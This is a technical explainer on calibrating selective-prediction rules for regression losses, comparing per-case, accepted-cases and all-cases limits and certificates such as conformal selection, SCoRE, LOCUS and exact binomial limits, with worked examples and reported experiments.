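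A loss model can also help if it has information that the predictor lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has its patients' medical histories. A model that is well calibrated on the images may still be wrong for patients with a particular history, and the hospital's loss model could learn this. The hospital could also use the histories to correct the predictions, which would reduce the errors instead of only flagging them.

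## Should the limit apply to each case, to the accepted cases or to all cases?

A user who wants "at most 10% large losses" could mean any of three limits:

- The *per-case limit* requires p(x) ≤ α at every accepted input.
- The *accepted-cases limit* requires a residual large-loss rate of at most α, so here the target rate η equals α.
- The *all-cases limit* requires a joint large-loss rate of at most α.

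A rule that meets the per-case limit also meets the other two, because the residual rate is an average of p(x) over the accepted inputs and the joint rate is never higher than the residual rate. The reverse doesn't hold. The choice of limit can more than triple the number of cases a rule accepts.

### What each limit accepts

Suppose again that p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 60%, so that 30% of all losses are large. If the user knows p(x) and accepts every input with p(x) up to a cut-off c, the rule accepts a share c/0.6 of all cases. Its residual rate is c/2, and its joint rate is the accepted share times the residual rate, or c²/1.2.

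At α = 10%, the per-case limit gives c = 10%. The accepted-cases limit requires c/2 = 10%, so c = 20%. The all-cases limit requires c²/1.2 = 10%, so c = 34.6%.

| Limit of 10% on | Highest accepted p(x) | Accepted | Residual rate | Joint rate | Good predictions flagged (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each case | 10% | 16.7% | 5% | 0.8% | 54% |
| accepted cases | 20% | 33.3% | 10% | 3.3% | 40% |
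| all cases | 34.6% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 10% | 22% |

Under the per-case limit, the decision on a case depends only on that case, but under the other two it also depends on the other cases. Suppose the user takes on a second group of cases, as large as the first, in which p(x) is zero. The per-case cut-off stays at 10%. The accepted-cases cut-off rises from 20% to 46%, and the all-cases cut-off rises from 34.6% to 49%, because the safe cases bring both averages down. Both of these limits would now accept a case with a 45% chance of a large loss that they would have flagged before.

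The limits also differ when the score is useless. If it ranks cases at random, about 30% of any accepted group will have large losses. No cut-off then meets the accepted-cases limit, so the user has to flag everything. Under the all-cases limit, the user can still accept a random third of the cases, as shown earlier.

### Why the default rule uses so little of its allowance

In the house-price experiment of Barreto and colleagues, the default rule with BART had a joint rate of about 0.8% (top row of the table), although the theorem allowed 10%. The joint rate, calculated as the acceptance rate times the residual rate, was below 2% in all 11 combinations of data set and loss model where the rule accepted enough cases to judge.

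The slack arises because the default rule approaches the per-case limit when its bounds are accurate, but its finite-sample theorem guarantees only the all-cases limit.

In the example with evenly spread p(x) and exact bounds, the loss exceeds its bound in 10% of cases. Of these ten percentage points, 8.33 come from flagged inputs, where nobody relies on the prediction. Another 0.83 come from accepted inputs whose loss is above the bound but within the tolerance. Only the remaining 0.83 are accepted large losses.

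The slack does allow a user to choose the tolerance after seeing the data, and it would disappear entirely if the user chose the worst possible tolerance for each case. But a user who settled on one tolerance in advance doesn't benefit from this freedom and still has to review more cases because of it.

For example, when Barreto and colleagues raised the threshold on wave energy with the network until the rule accepted 70.6% of cases, the residual rate was still 8.9%. A user with a 10% limit on accepted cases could therefore have sent about 29% of cases to review, instead of the 47% that the default rule sent.

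It is better to calibrate the rule for the limit the user wants than to use up the slack by raising α. If p(x) is spread evenly, raising α to 20% gives the default rule a residual rate of exactly 10%, and raising it to 34.6% gives a joint rate of exactly 10%. But the user would need to know the distribution of p(x) to find these settings, and the theorem would guarantee only that the joint rate is at most 20% in the first case and 34.6% in the second.

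### Calibrating the all-cases limit directly

The direct rule needs a score s(x), with lower values for safer inputs, and n calibration cases that played no part in building the score. For a new input x, the user counts the calibration cases that have a large loss and a score no higher than s(x). The rule accepts x if

(1 + count) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 10%, the rule accepts x if at most 99 calibration cases with large losses have scores no higher than x's. To find the threshold, the user ranks the calibration cases from lowest to highest score and finds the 100th large loss. Any new input with a lower score than that case is accepted.

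The proof is another counting argument. The new case and the 999 calibration cases make 1,000 cases in total. The new case becomes an accepted large loss only if it is one of the 100 lowest-scoring large losses among them. At most 100 cases meet this condition. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability is at most 10%. It is exactly 10% if there are no tied scores and always at least 100 large losses.

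The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, but the number of accepted cases does. With p(x) itself as the score, the rule accepts about 57.7% of cases in the example, against 16.7% for the default rule at the same α. For a LOCUS user, the natural score is 1 − F(τ | x), the loss model's estimate of p(x). It depends only on D₁, so D₂ can serve as the calibration sample. The user has to fix the tolerance first, because the count depends on it.

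Bai and Jin point out that this rule is an instance of conformal risk control, applied to a loss that counts only if the rule accepts the case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and continuous scores, the expected loss under conformal risk control is at most 2B/(n + 1) below α, where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 1 and n = 999, the gap is at most 0.2 percentage points, provided that accepting everything would break the limit.

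Their experiments support this. In one, the model outlined polyps in images of the gut and was allowed to miss at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. After calibration on 1,000 images, it missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In another, the model listed the kinds of objects in a photograph, again with a 10% limit on the share it missed. With 4,000 calibration images, the average was 9.96% and the standard deviation was 0.52 points.

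Conformal risk control assumes that each case's loss never rises as the rule becomes stricter. The accepted loss of a case has this property, since a stricter cut-off either leaves it unchanged or reduces it to zero. The residual rate doesn't, because it can rise when the rule accepts fewer cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for a loss without this property, the procedure's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the value of α. The accepted-cases limit therefore needs another method.

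### When 90% coverage leaves four out of five selections wrong

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows how badly an all-cases guarantee can serve a user who needs a limit on the accepted cases. In its data set of thousands of molecules, 3% are active against an HIV target. Accepting a molecule means selecting it for follow-up, and the bad outcome is that the molecule is inactive.

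They first tried ordinary conformal prediction, which gives each molecule a set of possible labels that contains the true one 90% of the time. They selected the molecules whose set contained only the label "active", but about 80% of these were inactive. When they raised the 90% to 99%, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive.

The coverage was still almost exactly as promised. At the 90% level, about nine in ten molecules had a prediction set with both labels, which can't be wrong, so all the errors were in the remaining tenth, which the rule selected. The joint rate, the share of all molecules that were both selected and wrong, was about 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, within the all-cases limit of 10%.

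A cruder remedy is to divide the allowed error rate by the number of new cases, which limits the chance of making any false selection. Jin and Candès found that this approach selected far fewer active molecules than their own method. It also needs a lot of data. For LOCUS with 1,000 new cases and a limit of 10%, α would be 0.01%, and the conformal quantile would exist only if D₂ had at least 9,999 cases.

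### Conformal selection

*Conformal selection*, a method by Jin and Candès, decides on a batch of m new cases together. For loss screening, it works as follows.

1. For each new case, compute p = (1 + count) / (n + 1), with the same count as in the direct rule above. This is the case's *conformal p-value*, and a low value is evidence that the loss is within the tolerance.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
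3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
4. Accept the k cases with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

Steps 2 to 4 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians have used since 1995 to test many hypotheses at once. It suits the accepted-cases limit because step 3 requires the estimated number of large losses to be at most a fraction α of the k accepted cases. For example, if a new case has a p-value of 0.03, about 3% of calibration cases have a large loss and a score at least as low. If the user accepts every new case up to that score, about 0.03m of them should have large losses.

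In the running example with 1,000 new cases, 999 calibration cases and α = 10%, the procedure accepts about 333 cases. The p-value cut-off is 0.1 × 333/1,000 = 0.033, so about 32 calibration cases with large losses may have scores at or below the score threshold. The direct rule for the all-cases limit uses the same p-values with a fixed cut-off of 0.10. As *Confidence on the Focal* notes, different cut-offs on these p-values control different kinds of error.

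The p-values all depend on the same calibration cases, so they aren't independent of one another. Jin and Candès nevertheless prove, for exchangeable cases, that

E[ accepted large losses / max(1, accepted cases) ] ≤ α.

The quantity on the left is the *false discovery rate*. Unlike the residual rate, it averages a fraction over batches and counts a batch with no accepted cases as zero. If the procedure accepts nothing in half of all batches, and 20% of the accepted cases in the other half have large losses, the false discovery rate is 10%, but the residual rate is 20%.

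The difference is greatest for a batch of one. The fraction is then 1 if the case is accepted and its loss is large, and 0 otherwise, so its average is the joint rate. A user who applies conformal selection to one case at a time therefore gets only the all-cases limit. With p(x) spread evenly, this user would accept 57.7% of cases, and 17.3% of the accepted cases would have large losses. As batches get larger, the false discovery rate approaches the residual rate.

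Deciding in batches also has a practical drawback, because the cut-off depends on the whole batch. The procedure can accept a house on Monday and flag an identical one on Tuesday because Tuesday's other houses were riskier.

### From counting large losses to adding up losses

If the tolerance is $70,000, counting large losses treats an error of $71,000 the same as an error of $1.2 million. A user who pays for errors in proportion to their size may prefer to limit the total or average loss. Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values), does this for any loss with a known maximum.

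Let R be the realized loss divided by its maximum, so that it lies between 0 and 1. A *risk-adjusted e-value* for a new case is a number e ≥ 0 that satisfies

E[R · e] ≤ 1.

A large e is evidence that the loss is small, because a variable that was often large together with R would break this condition. To limit the marginal deployment risk, which is the expected accepted loss averaged over all cases, the rule accepts a case if e ≥ 1/α. Let A be 1 if the rule accepts the case and 0 otherwise. Then A ≤ αe, since an accepted case has αe ≥ 1 and a flagged one has A = 0. Therefore

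E[R · A] ≤ α E[R · e] ≤ α.

Bai and Jin construct such an e by choosing a cut-off on the score in a way that treats the new case and the n calibration cases alike. They add up the losses of the cases at or below the cut-off. If the new case is among them, e is (n + 1) divided by this total, and otherwise e is zero. The product R · e is therefore (n + 1) times the new case's share of the total loss. The shares of all n + 1 cases add up to at most 1, and by exchangeability each has the same expected value, so the expected product is at most 1. Since R is unknown for the new case, they compute e for every possible value of R from 0 to 1 and keep the smallest e.

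In practice no one has to carry out this search for the all-cases limit. Bai and Jin prove that, at their recommended setting, the rule accepts x exactly when

(1 + total calibration loss at scores up to s(x)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This is the earlier direct rule with a sum in place of the count. The 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case, so if the maximum is high, the rule can need many calibration cases before it accepts anything. Suppose a user caps house-price errors at $1.5 million and wants accepted errors to average at most $7,000 over all houses. Then α is about 0.0047, and the rule needs at least 214 calibration cases.

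To limit the selective deployment risk, the average loss per accepted case, Bai and Jin compute slightly different e-values for a batch of m cases. They find the largest k for which at least k cases have e ≥ m/(αk), and accept those k cases. Each accepted case has 1 ≤ αke/m, so the average loss over the accepted cases is at most α/m times the sum of R · e over the batch, where R is a case's loss. The expected value of that sum is at most m, so the expected average loss is at most α.

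This version tends to be cautious. Dividing all the e-values by one random number between 0 and 1 lets the rule accept more cases, and Bai and Jin prove that the limit still holds. But the decision then depends partly on a random draw, which a clinician might find hard to explain to a patient.

For a user who only counts large losses, SCoRE has no advantage over conformal selection. Bai and Jin show that SCoRE then never accepts more cases than conformal selection, and that it accepts the same ones if e is computed only for R = 1.

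### SCoRE on drugs, hospital stays and X-ray reports

Bai and Jin tried SCoRE on three problems. The table shows how many cases they used for each purpose, with one of the four drug data sets as an example.

| Problem | Loss | To train the loss predictor | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | cost of pursuing an inactive compound | about 360 | about 270 | up to 270 |
| Intensive-care stays | squared error in predicted length of stay | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
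| Radiology reports | weighted count of wrong findings | 200 | 100 | 200 |

In drug discovery, the loss is zero if the selected compound is active. If it is inactive, the loss is a standard score for how difficult the compound is to synthesize, as a stand-in for the money wasted. The all-cases limit then caps the total waste, and the accepted-cases limit caps the average waste per selected compound. (In this application the test compounds also came from a different mix than the calibration compounds, so Bai and Jin used a reweighted version of the method.)

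The intensive care experiment used 10,000 patient records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. A random forest trained on half of them predicted length of stay, and a second random forest predicted the squared error of the first. Patients were also grouped into days of 50 predictions each to track the total error of the accepted predictions.

A model wrote the radiology reports from chest X-rays. A separate program compared each report with a radiologist's on 14 possible findings. A mismatch on a finding the radiologist had marked as present counted as one point of loss, and any other mismatch counted as half a point. The loss predictor used 12 measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how much several reports on the same image differed. A calibration sample of 100 is small for this purpose, because at a limit of 5% of the maximum loss, the 1 in the acceptance formula uses up about a fifth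 of the allowance.

Bai and Jin report that, across 100 random splits, SCoRE kept both kinds of risk within their limits in all three problems, and close to those limits for hospital stays and radiology reports. This is reassuring about the software and, for the drug data, about the estimated weights. Otherwise it mostly confirms a theorem that holds for any score. The number of cases the rule accepts is more informative, but the applications include no competing method to compare it with.

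The simulations compare SCoRE with other rules, using 1,000 calibration cases and limits from 5% to 50%. The other rules add a safety margin to the observed loss, large enough to cover every cut-off on a grid at once. With 101 cut-offs and 90% confidence, the margin in the simplest of these rules is about 6 percentage points, so that rule can't accept any cases at an all-cases limit of 5%. SCoRE accepted many more cases than these rules. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since their guarantee holds for most individual calibration samples, while SCoRE's holds on average over samples.

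### Which limit suits which user

The per-case limit suits decisions in which each accepted error affects a different person. A patient with a 20% chance of a harmful error doesn't benefit from other patients' predictions being safer. This limit sends the most cases to review, and a user has to trust the loss model to believe that the rule meets it.

Someone who receives the accepted cases as a group will usually want the accepted-cases limit. Jin and Candès describe a hospital that uses a model to set aside low-risk patients so that doctors can examine the rest. The hospital wants the share of high-risk patients among those set aside to be low, regardless of how many patients the doctors examine. This limit still lets through individual cases well above α, up to 20% in the running example.

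The all-cases limit suits a user who can tolerate a fixed number of errors, such as a lender who can absorb 100 bad valuations in every 1,000 applications. It can be a poor choice for other users. Bai and Jin describe a model that ranks a patient's possible diagnoses, which doctors then test for in order until they find the right one. Suppose there are 100 patients with 20 possible diagnoses each, and the loss is the share of the list that doctors test. At α = 10%, the all-cases limit allows an expected total of 200 tests. If the rule accepts only ten patients, doctors could test for all 20 diagnoses in each of them and still meet the limit, in which case the model would save no work. The accepted-cases limit allows an average of two tests per accepted patient.

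If some cases are worth more than others, the choice of limit can also change the order in which a rule should accept them. Bai and Jin prove that, with plenty of data, the best order under the all-cases limit is by expected loss divided by value, lowest first. Under the accepted-cases limit, it is by expected loss minus α, divided by value. Suppose case A has an expected loss of 0.2 and a value of 1, and case B has an expected loss of 0.5 and a value of 3. At α = 10%, the rule should accept B before A under the all-cases limit (0.17 against 0.20), but A before B under the accepted-cases limit (0.10 against 0.13). In Bai and Jin's three applications, the order made little difference.

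A rule that flags every case meets all three limits, because none of them requires it to accept anything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* criticizes SCoRE for not guaranteeing a minimum acceptance rate, and proposes that users set one along with the limit on accepted losses. If no threshold can be shown to satisfy both, its procedure reports that the task is infeasible, which is more useful than returning a rule that meets the limit only by accepting nothing.

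## How can a threshold be tuned on labelled data without losing the guarantee?

A user can tune the threshold and keep a guarantee if the observed rate of large losses is below the target by a margin that allows for chance and for every threshold the user tried. Without that margin, the tuned threshold may be a good guess, but it has no guarantee.

Barreto and colleagues describe the simplest recipe, LOCUS-Tuned. The user computes the loss bound for each of N validation cases. For each candidate threshold λ, the user then finds the share of large losses among the validation cases accepted at that threshold, and chooses the λ whose share is nearest to the target rate η.

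Barreto and colleagues call this recipe a heuristic, and it has no guarantee. If the observed rate at the chosen threshold equals η, the true rate is above η about half the time. The recipe also selects the threshold whose observed rate is nearest to η, even if that rate is above η. At η = 10%, it selects a threshold with an observed rate of 19% over one with a rate of zero.

The problem is worse when a threshold accepts few cases. Suppose the true residual rate at some threshold is 15%. If that threshold accepts 30 validation cases, there is a 32% chance that at most three of them have large losses, which gives an observed rate of 10% or less. With 300 accepted cases, the chance of a rate that low is below 1%. Searching many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one has a low observed rate by luck, and the recipe tends to pick such thresholds. Barreto and colleagues suggest a minimum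 acceptance rate, which removes the smallest groups but gives no guarantee.

The experiments don't show how close the recipe comes to η, because they tuned the threshold to accept 70% of cases instead. Tuning to an acceptance rate is much easier because it needs only the validation cases' bounds, not their losses, so chance variation in the losses can't affect the choice of threshold. At 70% acceptance, only the network on wave energy had a median residual rate below 10%.

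### The LOCUS certificate

Barreto and colleagues also give a version with a guarantee. Let G(λ) be the share of the N validation cases that the rule accepts, and H(λ) the share that it accepts and that have large losses. The observed residual rate is H(λ)/G(λ). The certificate raises the numerator and lowers the denominator:

certified rate(λ) = (H(λ) + ε_H) / (G(λ) − ε_G),

where

ε_G = √(ln(4/δ) / 2N) and ε_H = 2√(ln(2(N + 1)) / N) + ε_G.

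The user picks the largest λ with a certified rate of at most η, or flags everything if there isn't one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws of the calibration and validation samples, the true residual rate at that λ is at most η. The proof shows that, with this probability, H(λ) is within ε_H of its true value and G(λ) is within ε_G of its true value at every threshold simultaneously. The certified rate therefore bounds the true rate however the user picks the threshold.

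This certificate needs a lot of validation data. With 1,000 validation cases and δ = 10%, ε_G is 0.043 and ε_H is 0.217. Even if the rule accepted every case and none had a large loss, the certified rate would be 0.217/0.957, or 22.7%. The largest of the 13 data sets, wave energy, had 5,400 validation cases, and its lowest possible certified rate is 10.3%. So a 10% target couldn't have been certified on any of the data sets in the paper.

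In a more realistic case, the rule accepts 70% of the validation cases and 5% of those have large losses. To certify 10%, the user would need about 56,500 validation cases.

The first term of ε_H accounts for 0.174 of the 0.217. Barreto and colleagues say that more refined methods would remove its logarithm, which they kept for simplicity. But the whole term is unnecessary. For G(λ), they use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the largest gap between an observed distribution function and the true one. The same inequality works for H(λ) if we give every case without a large loss an infinite score, because H(λ) is then the observed distribution function of the new scores. Both margins then become ε_G, so the lowest certifiable rate with 1,000 cases drops from 22.7% to 4.5%, and the realistic case needs about 1,800 validation cases instead of 56,500.

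### Exact limits for one threshold

If the user fixes a single threshold in advance, a few dozen accepted cases can be enough to certify it. If the true residual rate were 10% or more, the chance of seeing no large loss in 22 accepted cases would be at most 0.9²², or 9.8%. So 22 accepted cases without a large loss certify a residual rate below 10% at 90% confidence.

With k large losses among n accepted cases, the user computes the probability of seeing k or fewer if the true rate were η:

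p = P(Binomial(n, η) ≤ k).

The threshold passes if p ≤ δ. At η = δ = 10%, the test allows one large loss in 38 accepted cases and two in 52. These are the exact binomial limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If there are no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n (Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*).

In the realistic example above, 80 accepted cases with four large losses are enough, which takes about 115 validation cases if 70% are accepted. The limit is much tighter than the LOCUS certificate, partly because it covers only one threshold and partly because it accounts for how rare large losses are among accepted cases. A count with an expected rate of 5% varies much less than one with a rate of 50%, but the LOCUS certificate has the same margins for both.

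### Paying for many thresholds

A user who tests 100 thresholds at δ = 10% and keeps any that passes has up to 100 chances to accept a bad one. The standard correction is to test each at δ/100. Even if every threshold were bad, the chance that any of them passed would be at most 100 × δ/100 = δ.

With the correction, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. With no large losses, certifying 10% now takes 66 accepted cases instead of 22. In the realistic case, it takes about 320 accepted cases, 16 of them with large losses, out of about 460 validation cases.

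Two methods avoid the correction. The first is to fix the order of the tests, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, run each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. However, the strictest thresholds accept few cases and may fail for that reason alone, which ends the search. The list should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough cases, which the user can find from the bounds in D₂.

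The other method splits the validation sample. The user picks a threshold on one half by any recipe, including the heuristic one, and tests only that threshold on the other half. With 1,000 validation cases and 70% acceptance, the second half contains about 350 accepted cases, and the threshold passes if at most 27 of them (7.7%) have large losses. Testing 100 thresholds on all 1,000 cases, each at level δ/100, allows at most 46 large losses among 700 accepted cases (6.6%). Splitting is a little more lenient here, but a user whose one threshold fails can't try another.

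Learn then Test, a general method for tuning a model's settings developed by Angelopoulos and co-authors, is based on tests of this kind. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the target, and it keeps only the settings for which the test rejects that hypothesis. It works for any bounded loss, even if the risk doesn't fall as the rule gets stricter. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already proposed a guaranteed-risk rule for classifiers in 2017. As Tan summarizes it, the rule picks a threshold that accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them at or below the target with probability 1 − δ. When the rule is applied to LOCUS, a large loss counts as an error, and a lower loss bound means higher confidence.

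For wave energy, the bound depends heavily on the choice of certificate. With the network and the default threshold, the rule accepted 52.9% of cases, and 2.3% of those had large losses. If 5,400 validation cases gave the same figures, the published LOCUS certificate would bound the rate of large losses among accepted cases at 22%. The bound would be 6.0% with the smaller margin and about 3.3% with exact binomial limits for 100 thresholds.

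### Guarantees that hold on average

All of these certificates hold with high probability, meaning that the tuned rule meets the target for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the validation sets a user might draw. Other methods, such as SCoRE for accepted cases, guarantee only that the rule meets the target on average over those sets.

A guarantee on the average residual rate does not imply a high-probability guarantee, or vice versa. With a target of 10%, if tuning gives a residual rate of 5% for half of all samples and 15% for the other half, the average meets the target, but half of all users get a threshold that misses it. If tuning gives 10% for nine samples in ten and 100% for the tenth, the high-probability guarantee holds at δ = 10%, but the average is 19%. Someone who tunes a threshold once and uses it for a year should probably prefer the high-probability guarantee, because they have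 only one sample and no later one to offset a bad result.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives an average guarantee for the accepted cases. The first step turns the residual rate into an ordinary average over all cases. Each case scores

- η if the rule flags it,
- 0 if the rule accepts it and its loss is within the tolerance,
- 1 if the rule accepts it and its loss is large.

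If the rule accepts a share a of cases with a residual rate r, the average score is (1 − a)η + ar, which is at most η exactly when r ≤ η. Flagging a good case raises its score from 0 to η, while flagging a bad one lowers its score from 1 to η. The score is therefore non-monotone, so ordinary conformal risk control gives no guarantee here.

The second step relies on stability instead of monotonicity. If the user could tune the threshold on the n labelled cases and the new case together, the average score of these n + 1 cases would be at most η by construction. By exchangeability, the new case's expected score would then also be at most η. But the user has to tune without the new case, which shifts the threshold slightly. If this shift raises the new case's expected score by at most β, tuning to η − β instead of η restores the guarantee.

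For a rule that accepts or flags, Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 max(η, 1 − η) E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. With n = 1,000, η = 10% and an average K of 3, this gives β = 0.0054. K is small if the observed rate climbs steadily through η as the threshold rises. It can be large if the score ranks cases badly and the observed rate hovers around η over a long stretch, since a single case can then move the threshold a long way.

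Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the ResNet-152 classifier, 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on accepted images. The estimate of β was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test at δ = 10% was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

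The weak point is the estimate of β. Angelopoulos estimates it with the bootstrap, by resampling the calibration cases and averaging the results, but leaves to future research a proof that this works. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is. This seems to matter little for a classifier that ranks cases well, like this one, but more for a weak loss model, where β is larger and probably harder to estimate.

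### A correction that depends only on the number of thresholds

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid having to estimate anything. They start from an example in which a search over thresholds defeats the average guarantee. At every threshold but the last, each case has a loss of 1 with probability p, independently of its loss at the others. At the last threshold the loss is always zero. If q is the chance that a bad threshold looks acceptable on the calibration sample, the expected loss after searching m bad thresholds is

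p(1 − (1 − q)^m).

With p = 20%, a target of 10% and 100 calibration cases, a bad threshold looks acceptable with probability 0.23%. Searching over 100 such thresholds gives an expected loss of 4%, which is within the target, but searching over 1,000 gives 18%. In practice, accepted groups overlap heavily from one threshold to the next, so a real search raises the expected loss less.

For losses between 0 and 1, independent cases and m thresholds, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

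D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds to 200 raises these only to 6.1 and 1.9 points. The paper also proves that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor for this selection rule, because in some populations the excess is of this size.

To meet the target η, the user aims for η − D. With Angelopoulos's score, the observed residual rate must then be at least D/a below η, where a is the acceptance rate, because the average score falls by only a times any fall in the residual rate. At 70% acceptance and η = 10%, the observed residual rate can be at most about 2% with 1,000 cases and 7.5% with 10,000. Exact binomial limits allow 6.6% with 1,000 cases and the same 100 thresholds.

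The corrected rule also needs a fallback, a last threshold whose expected loss is at most η − D. Flagging everything is the natural fallback, but under Angelopoulos's score its loss is exactly η for every case, so the theorem doesn't give exact control. Its proof still limits the excess to D times the probability that no threshold qualifies, so the problem is minor if one nearly always does.

Even with a guarantee on the average loss, the loss on one particular sample can have a large chance of exceeding the target. Aldirawi and colleagues ran an experiment on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, using 3,000 random splits with 2,500 images for calibration and 800 for testing. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections, and the target was 33%. Without a correction, the average test loss was close to the target, but the loss exceeded the target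 in about 48% of splits. Angelopoulos's correction reduced this only to 45%, while subtracting D reduced it to about 1%.

The average test loss with D subtracted was 31%, although the formula puts the reduced target at about 29%. The search probably often found no qualifying threshold and fell back on the last one, whose loss was about 32%. If so, some of the improvement came from a safe fallback rather than better tuning.

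### Guaranteeing an acceptance rate as well

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* begins by setting a confidence cut-off that accepts at least a chosen share of cases. None of the methods described so far ensures that the tuned rule accepts a useful number of cases.

One version, SCRC-T, computes the cut-off from the calibration inputs and the new input together. The accepted cases therefore remain exchangeable, and conformal risk control keeps its usual average guarantee on them. However, the cut-off must be recalculated for each new case. Conformal risk control also requires an output that can be adjusted. Here it enlarges a set of possible labels until the loss is low enough, but a single predicted price can't be enlarged, so SCRC-T doesn't solve a LOCUS user's problem.

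The other version, SCRC-I, sets both thresholds once and has a high-probability guarantee. It uses the same ratio as the LOCUS certificate but a smaller margin for the numerator, √(ln(4m/δ) / 2n), where m is the number of candidate pairs of thresholds. The same margins work for a fixed prediction, where m is now the number of acceptance thresholds. The realistic case with 100 thresholds then needs about 3,900 validation cases.

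The paper reports that the correction in SCRC-I makes the method only slightly more conservative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average loss among accepted cases was 9.6% against a target of 10%, with 70% acceptance and δ = 10%. But with the 10,000 calibration images described, the published formula should have kept the loss below 8%. The experiments therefore seem to have used a smaller correction than the one in the paper's proof.

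*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* covers three quantities at once: the average loss among accepted cases, the acceptance rate, and a utility that adds up the value of accepted cases and subtracts a cost for each flagged one. For large losses, the first part gives each case a value of zero if the rule flags it, −η if the rule accepts it and the loss is within the tolerance, and 1 − η if the rule accepts it and the loss is large. The residual rate is at most η exactly when the true mean of these values is zero or less. A threshold therefore passes if

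mean + √(2 × variance × ln(64m/δ) / n) + 7 ln(64m/δ) / (3(n − 1)) ≤ 0,

where the mean and variance are those observed on the certification sample. The variance is small when few accepted cases have large losses, so the margin shrinks in just the situation a user hopes for. Separate limits then check that the acceptance rate is above a floor chosen by the user and estimate the lowest plausible utility. Among the thresholds that pass, the procedure returns the one with the best lower limit on utility.

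The theorem requires at least 32 ln(32m/δ) / π cases, where m is the number of thresholds and π is the acceptance floor. With 100 thresholds and δ = 10%, that is about 660 cases for a floor of 50% and 3,300 for a floor of 10%. In the realistic case, testing the residual rate itself requires about 1,800 cases.

The paper's main comparison is with a simpler certificate that uses only the range of the loss, not its variance. On COCO, where the loss was the share of pixels labelled wrongly, the joint certificate could guarantee an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher. On ImageNet, the simpler certificate gave no useful limit at low acceptance rates. The joint certificate's margins were about ten times tighter than those of a baseline that did give one, though the two performed equally well when the rule accepted as many cases as possible. On ADE20K, another collection of labelled scenes,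 the joint certificate did worse than the simpler one. The loss there recorded only whether the labelling was good enough. Such a yes-or-no loss has the largest variance possible for its average, which probably removed most of the benefit of using the variance. Other certificates that use the variance, but limit the risk at only one pair of thresholds, can do better than the joint certificate in some settings.

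A large loss is also a yes-or-no event, so the ADE20K result is a warning for users of loss bounds. It helps that large losses should be rare among accepted cases, which keeps the variance low. But exact binomial limits are available for yes-or-no losses, and they need fewer cases. The table gives the approximate number of validation cases needed in the realistic scenario, with 70% acceptance, an observed residual rate of 5%, η = 10% and δ = 10%.

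| Certificate | Thresholds covered | Validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial limit | one, fixed in advance | 115 |
| Exact binomial limits at δ/100 | 100 | 460 |
| Joint certificate | 100 | 1,800 |
| LOCUS certificate with the smaller margin | all | 1,800 |
| SCRC-I margins | 100 | 3,900 |
| LOCUS certificate as published | all | 56,500 |

If the tolerance is fixed and large losses only need to be counted, the binomial limits are the obvious choice. The joint certificate needs more cases, but is worth using if the size of the loss matters or the user also needs a guaranteed acceptance rate.

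### What has to be fixed before looking at the losses

The user may use the validation losses only to make choices that the certificate covers. The predictor, the loss model and the correction t must be fixed without them, as must the list of candidate thresholds if the certificate depends on its length. For the joint certificate, the user must also fix the risk target, the acceptance floor and δ in advance.

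Some methods let the user choose the target rate η after seeing the results on the labelled data. The LOCUS certificate and the binomial limits at δ/m each give upper limits on the residual rate that hold at every threshold on the list simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The user can plot these limits against the acceptance rate and then choose a combination of the two. Testing thresholds in a fixed order requires choosing η beforehand, because η determines where the search stops.

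The user has to choose the tolerance before tuning the threshold, because the guarantee for a tuned threshold covers only one definition of a large loss. Under the default rule, the user could choose the tolerance later. A user who is undecided between five tolerances can treat each pair of tolerance and threshold as a separate candidate. With 100 thresholds that makes 500 pairs, and certifying a 10% limit when no accepted case has a large loss then takes 81 accepted cases instead of 66.

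If no threshold passes and the user collects more cases and tests again at the same δ, the total chance of a wrong certificate can exceed δ. Planning for two attempts at δ/2 each keeps that chance at or below δ.

The level α needs more care because it can serve two purposes. Barreto and colleagues also describe a version of their recipe that keeps λ = τ and picks the α whose observed residual rate is nearest to η. For tuning the residual rate, this is equivalent to tuning λ, because each α on a list defines a set of accepted inputs, and the binomial limits apply to these sets just as they do to the sets defined by thresholds. As shown earlier, this version may rank the inputs slightly better.

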